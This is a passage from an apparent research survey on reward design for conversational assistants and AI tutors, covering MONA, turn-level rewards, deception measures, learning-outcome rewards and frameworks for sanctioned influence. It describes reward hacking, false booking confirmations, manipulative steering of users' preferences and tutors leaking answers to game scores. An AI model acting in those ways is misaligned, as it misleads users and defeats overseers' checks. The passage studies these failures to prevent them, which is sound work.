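Farquhar and colleagues also tried an approval score based on results. A second model, kept fixed during training, continued from the agent's step to the end of the episode, and the final reward became the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate its step with its own later ones, but it quickly learned to take a first step that led the fixed model to complete the reward hack. CollabLLM's reward has the same structure, since it scores a reply by simulating the turns that follow.

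The paper ranks ways of setting approval by how safe they are likely to be. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if she could finish the task from there herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for her to estimate how useful the step would be if the agent continued, without seeing what the agent does next. They also consider handing the estimate to a prediction market, but warn that traders may notice that a trick will raise the final reward and bet on it without telling anyone it is a trick.

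This conflicts with the advice from RLHS, in which Liang and colleagues made a shop chatbot more honest by showing the customer a simulated outcome before she rated the chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses single-step reward hacking but can bring back multi-step reward hacking. Hindsight exposes a false claim about a television, while withholding the outcome from the scorer helps against an assistant that gradually changes what the customer wants from a television.

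### What MONA does not prevent

MONA has no effect on flattery that is rewarded immediately. If an overseer likes a reply that praises a weak essay, the reply earns its full reward in one step. The same applies to a false booking confirmation if the overseer cannot see the booking tool's error message. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want to combine MONA with better oversight of single steps, and advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. MONA also gives no guarantee about habits a model picked up elsewhere in training.

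MONA also limits what an assistant can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given that move a low score, so MONA would probably not have taught it. An assistant trained with MONA would also miss a way of motivating runners that works for reasons no coach yet understands. It would miss manipulative strategies that no overseer would think of too, but a developer can't exclude those without also excluding the useful strategies that overseers don't understand.

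Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for properties so important that even rare disguised failures are unacceptable, when the developer doesn't trust the available monitor to find them all. Influence on users arguably fits this exception. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a filter caught most false confirmations but let through questions that steered people away from travelling. But none of the MONA experiments included a user whose wishes the agent could change, so the causal argument is the only reason to expect MONA to help there.

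### Approval for a clarifying question

The spreadsheet with the ambiguous date shows how approval could preserve the habit of asking. An overseer reads the request and a proposed reply, before the user has answered. She estimates the chance $\hat{p}$ that a guess would be right and scores the two replies by their expected value to the user:

$$r^{A}(\text{guess}) = 0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{p} \qquad r^{A}(\text{ask}) = 0.9$$

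The question scores higher whenever $\hat{p}$ is below 2/3. Multi-turn training should reach the same threshold, but here the reward includes no later turns. The overseer's estimate can also be fairly rough. If the true probability is 0.5, she decides wrongly only when her estimate exceeds it by more than 1/6.

Approval also separates a helpful question from a leading one. Suppose that 20% of the travellers who want a train to Palermo switch to a flight when the assistant asks "Have you ruled out flying?", and that 70% switch after "You wouldn't mind flying, would you?" (invented figures). If success means completing the last request, the earlier formula $0.4 + 0.55\,q$ gives a success rate of 51% for the neutral question and 78.5% for the leading one. An overseer who scores the questions before anyone answers doesn't have this reason to prefer the leading one. She can mark it down for pushing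 the traveller, and her score doesn't depend on how many travellers give in.

That protection weakens if the developer regularly shows the overseer which questions ended in bookings, or trains a model of her approval on the same data. She may come to approve of leading questions without noticing why they work. But an overseer who never learns about results can't correct her mistaken ideas about which questions help. *Asking What Matters* offers a compromise by scoring questions on fixed criteria that draw on earlier experiments on task success, and the assistant in training can't change those results.

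It is uncertain how much of the gain would remain under approval. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a reward model trained on preferences between single replies chose clearly worse clarifying questions than a procedure that simulated the next turn. Raters who compare replies may not be estimating how useful each will be later, so an overseer instructed to estimate this might do better. But she would still have to guess the user's answer, which the simulation provides.

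### Turn-level rewards that use what happens next

Four recent methods reward an assistant separately for each turn of a conversation. All four rewards depend on something that happens after the reply, so none is an approval reward in MONA's sense. Their effect on the assistant's influence over users varies with what they measure.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, from March 2026, starts from a single reward $R$ at the end. A second model learns from finished conversations to predict $R$ as a sum of contributions, one for each turn. In the more stable version, the method divides the reward in proportion to weights $w_k$ computed from these contributions:

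$$r_k = w_k R, \qquad \sum_{k} w_k = 1$$

When each turn had its own reward, the assistant's accuracy was 32.5% on mathematics problems that a simulated student revealed in pieces, compared with 29.1% when every turn shared the same final reward. It also wrote less than half as much. Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and the turn rewards matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected from random picks.

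The weights add up to 1, so the rewards for a conversation still add up to $R$. In these experiments $R$ came from checks such as whether an answer was correct, so changing the user's mind would do little to raise it. If $R$ were the grant applicant's total rating, persuasion would raise $R$ more, and a model that predicts ratings well would learn to credit the persuasive turns.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) assigns credit based on the user's next reaction. A simulated user privately labels each message it writes. The assistant's preceding work gets +1 if the user confirms, closes the conversation or supplies requested information, and −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind. The method compares each reaction with those at the same point in other conversations about the same task,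 and adds half of the result to the usual credit from a check of the final outcome.

Across nine customer service domains, this raised the average success rate by 5.91 percentage points for an eight-billion-parameter model and by 10.22 for a larger one. The gains were concentrated in telecoms, where users carry out some steps on their own devices. With the larger model, one telecoms score rose from 26.3% to 83.6%, while one retail score fell from 69.0% to 62.3%. The smaller model's telecoms gain depended on whether each reaction was marked positive or negative, since it disappeared when those signs were assigned at random.

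These labels can encourage influence rather than prevent it. When the traveller learns that the train to Palermo takes more than a day and decides to fly, the honest explanation gets −1 because she changed her mind. The final check usually limits the damage, but it doesn't help when every conversation in a group has the same outcome. Suppose four attempts at a booking all fail. In two, the assistant admits it and the user objects. In the other two, it claims success and the user closes the conversation. The outcome credit is zero for all four, while the reaction credit is −0.5 for the admissions and +0.5 for the lies. Zhao and colleagues cap the weight of reactions to reduce such risks, but acknowledge that this doesn't eliminate them. They also note that their reward isn't potential-based, so the theorem about unchanged policies doesn't apply.

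In June 2026, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, went further and made the user's feelings the target. Their simulator tracks a user's negative emotion $a$ and her relationship with the assistant $t$, both from 0 to 100, and each turn $\tau$ earns

$$r_\tau = \frac{(a_{\tau-1} - a_\tau) + (t_\tau - t_{\tau-1})}{200}$$

A reply that lowers the user's anger from 80 to 60 and raises her trust from 20 to 30 earns a reward of 0.15. Training that combined these rewards with a score for the user's final state raised a small Qwen model's benchmark score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user ends in the same state she began in.

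The single-turn rewards add up to the total change in the user's feelings, so they favour whatever produces that change. Someone who is upset may want to be comforted. But in one of the benchmark's four types of scene, the assistant must rebuild trust after its own mistake, and convincingly assuring the user that the problem is fixed could earn as much reward as fixing it.

### Gaming a reward for learning about the user

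*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) gives an assistant a bonus reward for learning what type of user it is talking to. The assistant keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each type of user, and updates it after every message. The bonus is the change in a potential $\phi(b)$ that measures how good the belief is. With simulated students and people looking for exercise advice, assistants trained with the bonus learned more about the users and adapted to them better than assistants trained without it.

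There are two natural ways to measure a belief. One is the probability it assigns to the user's true type, which a developer knows in simulation. The other is certainty, measured as low entropy, which needs no true answer. Suppose half of all users like short explanations and half like detailed ones, so the assistant begins with one bit of entropy. It can ask an open question, after which it is 90% sure of each user's type and right nine times out of ten. Or it can remark that busy people always prefer the short version, after which 95% of users ask for short explanations, whatever they liked before. (These figures are invented.)

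| What the assistant does | Fall in entropy | Average rise in probability of the original type |
|---|---|---|
| Asks an open question | 0.53 bits | 0.32 |
| Steers everyone towards short explanations | 0.71 bits | 0 |

The entropy reward favours steering, because a user is easier to predict once the assistant has told her what to like. Wan and colleagues observed what they call controlling behaviour with this reward. Steering gains nothing when the developer scores the assistant's belief about the user against the user's type recorded at the start. If the assistant steers users away from detail, it becomes confidently wrong about those who preferred detail, which cancels what it gains with the others. Wan and colleagues also found that conversations became longer when the assistant earned a reward at every turn for the quality of its belief rather than for the improvement. Each further turn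 then rewards the assistant again for what it already knows.

Under the theorem, the bonus should not change the best policy, because it is a change in potential. But Wan and colleagues apply the theorem on the assumption that a user's type stays fixed, and steering violates that assumption. In a conversation of limited length, the developer also has to set the final potential to zero, or the assistant keeps the reward for how certain it is of the user's type at the end. Real users have no recorded type to score against, so only the more easily gamed measure is available.

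### Scoring beliefs against the facts

A reward can depend on the user's state of mind and still discourage some influence, if the developer compares that state with something the assistant can't change. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, do this for deception. In their main training task, a seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house. A language model estimates after each message what the buyer believes about a list of the house's features. If $\phi$ now stands for the true features, $b_0$ and $b_n$ for the buyer's beliefs before and after $n$ messages from the seller, the measure is

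$$D = \frac{1}{n}\big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\big)$$

The measure rises when the buyer ends up further from the truth. Of the five measures tested, it agreed best with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was (correlation 0.79). The model receives the training reward only when the conversation ends.

Training a Llama model to keep the measure low reduced it to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 78% below the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. The score for the seller's task fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice. Some of the loss may be visits that the seller had won by misleading people, which an honest seller ought to lose.

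The measure covers only the listed features, and a developer needs to know the truth about each of them. It also doesn't detect a seller who lets a mistake stand. If the buyer wrongly assumes there is a garage and the seller never mentions it, her belief is as wrong at the end as at the beginning, so the difference is zero. The measure doesn't cover preferences either. The assistant that picks the most alarming true facts about running injuries would get a good score while talking the runner out of the marathon, because it brings her beliefs about those facts closer to the truth.

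## What happens when tutors are rewarded for what students learn?

Suppose a pupil asks an AI tutor to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 for her homework. If the tutor writes out the solution, she copies it and rates the reply 0.9. If it asks what she could do to both sides first, she has to think, and she rates the reply 0.5. On a test a week later, without the tutor, she has a 30% chance of solving a similar equation if she copied solutions and a 70% chance if she worked through hints. (These figures are all invented.) A next-turn reward favours writing out the solution, even though she learns more from hints.

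Counting more turns in the reward doesn't help by itself. Over ten exercises, the student's ratings add up to 9.0 if the tutor gives solutions and 5.0 if it gives hints, and counting finished exercises would also favour solutions. The reward has to measure what the student can do after tutoring, without the tutor's help, as a learning-outcome reward does.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict in a field experiment. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomised trials, 839 Turkish high school students practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4, with GPT-4 prompted to withhold direct answers, or without AI, and then took an exam without help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% compared with no AI. The review puts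 the exam loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile. Students whose chatbot withheld answers scored almost the same on the exam as those without AI (−0.01 standard deviations). A developer who used practice scores as the reward would therefore have favoured unrestricted GPT-4 over no AI, although it lowered exam scores.

Rewarding a tutor for learning outcomes creates an influence incentive, as Carroll and colleagues define it, because every policy that maximises the reward changes what the student knows. Students seek that change when they come to a tutor.

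### One round of training

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations with a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B. The problems came from a mathematics collection and had a single numerical answer, which the student model found between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. Each round of training has five steps:

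1. The tutor and the student discuss a problem for up to 16 messages. In half of the conversations, the student opens with an attempt of its own.
2. The tutor stops, and the student model writes several final answers.
3. A program compares these with the correct answer. The share that is right is the success score $r_{\text{sol}}$.
4. Another language model reads the conversation and judges, twice each, whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether it was helpful. If all four verdicts are favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, otherwise 0.
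5. The procedure repeats this for eight conversations about the same problem, and GRPO makes the replies in the better ones more likely.

The reward for a conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a conversation that any of the verdicts rejects.

Doing this with real students would be very hard. One pass through the 10,000 training problems takes 80,000 conversations. An ordinary trial that randomises individual students needs about 435 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, and it compares only two tutors.

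### What withholding the answer costs

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family to count leaked solutions.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
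| $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained without the success score | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ removed most of these leaks and lowered success by only 5.3 points. Larger penalties reduced success more for each leak they prevented. However, $\lambda = 1.25$ did better than $\lambda = 1$ on both measures, probably because training runs vary by chance.

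The formula shows which students a tutor has most reason to cheat. Suppose good tutoring would bring the student's success rate to $s$, a leaked answer would bring it to 1, and the judges detect a leak with probability $d$. Leaking then pays when

$$1 - d\lambda > s$$

With perfect judges and $\lambda = 0.5$, leaking raises the tutor's reward with any student who would still fail more than half the time after good tutoring. The incentive is therefore strongest on hard problems and with weak students, who most need to be taught. At $\lambda = 1$, perfect judges would remove the incentive. If the judges catch only 70% of leaks, the tutor still gains by leaking whenever $s$ is below 0.3.

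A tutor can also give the answer away in pieces. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with low penalties often asked questions such as "2+3=?", which leave the student only the last sum to work out.

The larger problem is that the student model can see the whole conversation when it writes its final answers, so its final attempt isn't really unaided. It is like a pupil solving the same equation again, immediately, with the tutor's notes open. The model stays fixed throughout training, could succeed by copying, and can't forget anything. The success score therefore measures how useful the conversation is for answering one problem, which may have little to do with what a person would remember or could apply elsewhere. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real students, and that truly measuring learning would require testing later whether students can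 transfer what they learned.

### Rewards closer to the tutor's reply

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), Scarlatos and colleagues had shortened the time between a reply and its reward by giving the tutor feedback on every turn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as combining a score for pedagogical quality with a student model's prediction of whether the student's next response will be correct, and favoring replies that do well on both.

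However, a tutor can get a correct next response more easily than it can help a pupil learn. In an invented example, a pupil has a 40% chance of solving the next equation and a 95% chance of correctly dividing 12 by 3. The tutor gets more reward from the prediction of the pupil's response by asking the division question. The score for pedagogical quality has to offset this advantage, which it can do only if it penalizes questions that are too easy.

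*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) rewards the tutor based on scores from a language model judge, not on the student's success. The judge reads each finished conversation and scores the tutor on eight criteria, including accuracy, not leaking the answer, adapting to the student and emotional support. An incomplete lesson scores zero on all of them. The simulator keeps an explicit record of which pieces of knowledge the simulated student has mastered and updates it as the lesson proceeds. The developers could have rewarded growth in that record, but they used it only to inform the judge, so the tutor is rewarded for what looks like good teaching to a judge with access to the record.

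Rewarding tutors for what students learn made the lessons much longer. In a comparison of successive versions, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, while the conversations grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. Chang and colleagues then added a penalty for length. They sorted each score into one of five bands and let extra turns reduce it only to the bottom of its band, so a long, good lesson still scored higher than a short, poor one. The final version averaged 6.9 rounds and scored 92.9, though its score for guiding the student with questions dropped from 93.3 to 88.6.

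The average score also rose when the judge was a different model from the one used in training, from 69.1 for the starting model to 84.2 for PEARL. Experienced teachers compared conversations without knowing which tutor wrote them. They preferred PEARL to the starting model 66% of the time, counting ties as half, but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL. Their preference is useful evidence because teachers can recognise an explanation that is confusing or gives too much away, but it doesn't measure learning, and no real student took a test.

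### A chess tutor trained on a learned student

All three methods rely on a model that stands in for the student. In *StudentSim* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tried to build a better stand-in from records of real learners. For chess, they first trained a small model on 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess, then made separate versions for 30 players with 1,000 records each. These versions predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the player.

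Yang and colleagues also measured how well the simulators responded to teaching. After a wrong move and some advice, StudentSim changed to the best move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This result is harder to interpret as a strength. The advice came from a language model and the correct move from a chess engine, so the records don't show what the players would have done after reading the advice. A simulator that always took the advice would score 100%, but many real players would misunderstand it or choose another bad move. Training a tutor on a simulator that learns too readily would give a misleading picture of how well the tutor teaches, just as a simulator that never learns would.

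To test the idea, Yang and colleagues trained a chess tutor with GRPO. The tutor sees a position and a player's recorded mistake, and writes advice. The simulator trained on all players together, rather than one of the individual versions, then chooses a new move, and a chess engine calculates how much better it is. The researchers compared this tutor with the same tutor before reinforcement learning and with one trained using GPT-5.4 as the student. Eight competitive chess players, who didn't know which tutor had written which advice, provided 74 sets of ratings.

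| Tutor | Advice without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to the trained simulator, but the tutor trained with it also had two rewards that the GPT-5.4 version lacked. One scored whether the advice followed the intended teaching style, and the other penalised false descriptions of the board. The biggest improvements were in personalisation and accuracy, the qualities these rewards target. Guidance quality, which is closest to what the simulated move measures, was only 0.32 points higher than without reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra rewards still depend on StudentSim, because they use its internal representations,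 which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a practical advantage, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of a more realistic student from that of checking the advice directly.

The percentages correspond to 67, 56 and 53 acceptable pieces of advice out of 74. The difference of three between the GPT-5.4 version and the version trained without reinforcement learning could easily be due to chance. The raters were strong players judging advice meant for someone else, so the study doesn't show whether the advice would help anyone play better.

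Rewarding a tutor for the student's next move in the same position has the same weakness as rewarding one for the student's answer to the same equation. The tutor can earn the reward most simply by telling the student the best move.

### What real students have learned

This lack of evidence from learners is common. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of language-model tutors published up to August 2026. Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only 10 measured learning in people, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the other 78 studies never set out to show that students learn, so the counts don't show that those tutors failed. But researchers know much more about how tutoring conversations look than about what students retain from them.

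The trials that did measure learning disagree. In the Turkish experiment, withholding answers prevented most of the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly cautions that this isn't evidence of a learning gain. Students with the restricted chatbot did about as well as those with none. A tutor trained only to avoid leaking answers might likewise do no better than having no tutor. The simulated results also suggest this, since the tutor trained without the success score leaked few answers but didn't help much.

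In another trial in the *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* review, unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access raised them by 0.13, which could have been due to chance. In undergraduate physics, a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. So unrestricted access to an assistant doesn't always prevent learning, and a fixed penalty for giving answers may be too strict for students who would study a worked solution instead of copying it.

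Trials from 2026 also had mixed results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* summarises three randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at mathematics and reading while they had AI help, but then gave up sooner and did worse on tasks without it. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people received AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring for questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Gains with AI were statistically equivalent to gains with expert human tutors, so any difference was probably small. The best AI tutor beat the human average in five of seven subject areas, but choosing the best of several tutors after seeing the results favours tutors that did well by luck.

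A separate problem is that a reward computed only from completed lessons leaves out students who never start one. According to Adak and colleagues, a two-year school experiment by Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that giving students access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, didn't automatically lead them to use it for substantial tutoring.

Chung and colleagues (2026; also described by Adak and colleagues) ran the closest thing to a field test of reinforcement learning. Over five months in high schools, a reinforcement learning system chose each student's next exercise based on signals from their work, while a language model did the tutoring. On an unaided final exam, which served as an independent check, these students did better than those who worked through a fixed sequence. This supports training the choice of exercises, but it doesn't show whether training the tutor's replies would also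 help.

### Raising the score without teaching

How well a learning-outcome reward works depends on how well the test behind it measures learning. Each shortcut below raises some version of the reward but can be detected with a suitable test.

| Shortcut | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Giving away the answer, whole or in pieces | A new problem of the same kind, without the conversation |
| Teaching a trick that works only on the test's questions | Problems in an unfamiliar form, which the tutor never met in training |
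| Asking easier questions | The same fixed questions for every student, whatever the tutor chose |
| Cramming | A second test weeks later |
| Making lessons longer | A comparison group that studies for the same time |
| Relying on simulated students who learn too readily | Useless or wrong advice for the simulator, then a trial with people |

For the pupil with the equation, a new problem might be 5(x + 1) = 30. She can't solve it by repeating a leaked "x = 6", but she can solve it with a rule such as "divide by the number in front, then undo the bracket", without understanding why the rule works. The rule isn't enough if the test asks her to set up an equation from a story about ticket prices. This kind of transfer test also makes it harder for the tutor to benefit from knowing what the test contains, as long as the developer keeps changing the questions.

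The tutor must also have no control over the test questions. If the pupil can choose her own goal for the week and the test covers only that goal, the tutor gains by persuading her to pick an easier topic, much as an assistant gains when a traveller accepts an easier booking. A fixed test removes this incentive, but the tutor can still drill her until she passes and hates mathematics, because her interest in the subject isn't part of the score.

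The timing of the test matters because the teaching method that gives better results at first can give worse results later. The traveller, for example, learned more Italian words in one evening but remembered more after three short sessions. Adak and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues as evidence that immediate success and lasting learning need not go together. Rewarding a tutor for results at the end of the lesson would therefore encourage cramming, even if those results came from real students solving new problems.

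*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials that made the comparison fair by keeping study time about equal. The participants were British pupils preparing for GCSE science exams. One group spent about 30 minutes a week on an activity with an AI tutor called Medly, and the other spent 30 minutes a week revising the same topic with any other materials they liked. If the control group had done nothing, any benefit of the tutor might have come from the two extra hours of study over the four weeks.

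The easiest check on a simulated student is a placebo. A developer can give the simulator friendly advice with no useful content, or a confident explanation of the wrong method, and see whether its answers still improve. If they do, part of the tutor's reward comes from the simulator's own ability. Adak and colleagues warn that a simulator can act confused when the underlying model can already produce the answer, and that it can share biases with the judge. Testing a tutor on several simulators helps identify habits that earn rewards with only one of them. PEARL, for example, improved by 11.0 to 14.9 points with three different simulators. But all of them may follow the tutor more closely than a tired pupil would, and only a trial with real pupils can show whether they do.

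A developer can use these tests without turning each one into a training reward. Simulated lessons are practical for the thousands of comparisons that training needs, and the developer can then use delayed tests with real students to choose between a few finished tutors. Choosing tutors this way lengthens the effective horizon to weeks, as with any live test of different versions. But the test result doesn't depend on whether the student is pleased, so a tutor can't score better merely by lowering her expectations.

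## When has a user sanctioned influence, and can a reward say so?

A student who plans to become a nurse asks an AI tutor to teach her algebra for an entrance exam. She has agreed to gain a skill she lacks, and perhaps to be pushed when she would rather stop. She hasn't agreed to become dependent on the tutor for every equation, or to let it change her mind about nursing. Sanctioned influence is a change in the user that she asked for, within limits she set. Her case suggests four tests for it:

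- She stated the aim beforehand. If the tutor decides in the third week that what she really needs is more ambition, she may well agree, but by then it has had three weeks to bring her round.
- She would accept the means if she saw them. She would hardly object to learning that each exercise was slightly harder than the last. She would object to learning that the tutor had invented classmates who were ahead of her.
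- The side effects stay within the agreed domain. Coming to enjoy mathematics is probably inside it, while giving up nursing is outside.
- She can withdraw. She can't really do so if the tutor makes her feel guilty for leaving, or if she can no longer study without it.

The last test conflicts with the earlier advice to count abandoned tasks as failures, because that scoring gives a tutor a reason to talk students out of leaving. One solution is to give a withdrawal the score the developer would have predicted for that student at that moment. If the prediction is accurate, the tutor neither gains nor loses when the student leaves.

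### Which version of her should give the score?

Carroll and colleagues compare objectives that handle changing preferences differently. They use their dynamic-reward model, in which a person's scores depend on her state of mind.

The simplest option is to keep scoring the tutor by what the student wanted at the start, as with the recorded goal for the grant application. But then the reward doesn't adjust when her goals change. If she wants exam tricks in September but by November would rather understand why they work, the tutor still earns its reward by supplying tricks. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. If he later recovers by chance, the best policy under this objective turns him back into one.

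To avoid lock-in, a developer can score each step by the preferences the user would have had by then without the system:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

This lets her preferences develop, but only as they would have done without help. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a tutor she would have a 60% chance of giving up on mathematics by week ten. A student who has given up scores another lesson −1, and one who hasn't scores it +1. The lesson in week ten then scores $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so this objective favours cancelling it, even if the real student has become keen to have it.

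A developer could also forbid influence outright. The system may then use only policies under which the user's states of mind develop exactly as they would without the system, and it chooses the one of these that she scores highest at the time. But Carroll and colleagues count beliefs as part of a state of mind, so the system can't teach her anything. In all five examples for which they list the best policies, the system does nothing under this constraint.

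### Giving every version of her a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that some policy could produce thinks it at least as good as having no system:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

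Here $\Theta$ is the set of all reachable states of mind. If several policies pass, the system must choose a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some version of her and worse for none.

The table applies the rule to the student, with invented scores for a whole year.

| Version of the student | No tutor | Teaches algebra | Teaches algebra and promotes engineering |
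|---|---|---|---|
| Today, planning to be a nurse | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Has learned algebra, still planning to be a nurse | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Won over to engineering | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Teaching algebra scores higher than having no tutor in every row, so the rule permits it. Promoting engineering fails because two versions of her would rather have no tutor, and the 9 from the version it has persuaded can't offset their preference. Unlike the sum of Bob's scores, the rule compares scores only within a row, so it never weighs one state of mind against another.

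Another possible version of the student has become convinced that mathematics isn't for people like her. She scores having no tutor 3 and being taught 2, so teaching algebra now fails too, and only having no tutor passes. She might exist only if a cruel tutor had produced her, but because she is reachable, she can veto the kind tutor as well. A more persuasive system can produce more versions of a person, and each added version can only shrink the set of permitted policies. The developer could count only the versions that the proposed tutor would produce, but the tutor could then avoid a veto by preventing the student from becoming a version who would object.

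In four of the five examples from Carroll and colleagues, the rule recommends inaction. In the fifth, which they call implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His original self would score drinking two units 0, but his frightened self scores it −5, partly because he is so worried. The rule permits frightening him anyway, because each self compares drinking two units with drinking one, and the frightened self would be worried either way, so the worry doesn't affect the comparison. Yet he might well have refused to be frightened, even to reach the amount he wanted to drink.

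The rule can also permit influence that nobody requested. In another of their examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor prefers either career to staying stuck, so the rule lets the system persuade Taylor into either one. Taylor would have sanctioned this by asking for a push, but not by asking only for a list of vacancies.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always satisfies the rule, so the rule is likely to recommend doing nothing in practice. The first claim is too strong. Inaction always passes the comparison with having no system, but the Pareto efficiency requirement excludes it in Taylor's case. The prediction still seems right, since real people disagree with their earlier selves about many things.

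These failures all arise because a reward function in this model scores situations and actions, not the change from one state of mind to another. The student therefore can't express that she wants to learn algebra but keep her career plans. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that reward functions could score such changes directly. As things stand, a formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish Diana's trainer from Bob's recommender. If Diana asked last week for nudges whenever she was tired, that request distinguishes the two cases, and the developer has to record it separately.

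### Limits instead of vetoes

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits that a developer can set by degree. The most relevant one compares the user's average state of mind under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with the average under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

The distance $d$ also has a cap at each step. The reference policy can be something other than inaction, and for education the paper suggests a human tutor. The algebra lessons then use up little of the budget $B$, because a tutor would have taught her much the same, while a campaign for engineering uses up more.

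The use of averages creates a loophole. A tutor that tossed a coin to decide whether to push her towards engineering or away from it could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget. The paper also gives no values for $B$ or the cap, and describes both as choices that depend on evidence and moral judgement.

Two of its other limits resemble the tests above. The assistant must not make the student's factual beliefs less accurate, which rules out the invented classmates. She must also endorse the whole course of events in hindsight. On its own, this second limit has the same weakness as a final rating, because a student who has been won over to engineering will endorse having been won over.

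### Withholding credit for one kind of effect

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) leave the system free to affect the user but remove the reward it would get by changing her preferences. They call part of a situation delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the student's career plans.

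Let $Z$ stand for the delicate variables, $\bar a$ for a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ for the values that $Z$ would have had after the default action. The system then scores an action $a$ by

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward if the system takes action $a$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, while the delicate variables develop as they would have after $\bar a$. All other variables respond to the system's actual actions.

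Suppose ordinary lessons lead to an exam mark of 70. If the tutor spends part of each lesson promoting engineering, the student gains a new ambition, practises more and gets 78. Ordinary training on exam marks rewards the promotion. The path-specific objective instead rewards the mark the same lessons would have led to if her plans had developed as they would have by default. With less time for algebra and no new ambition, she might have got 67, so the promotion lowers the reward by three marks compared with ordinary lessons. Better explanations still earn full credit, because they work through her skill, which isn't on the delicate list. MONA withholds credit for every later reward, whether it comes through her skill or her ambition.

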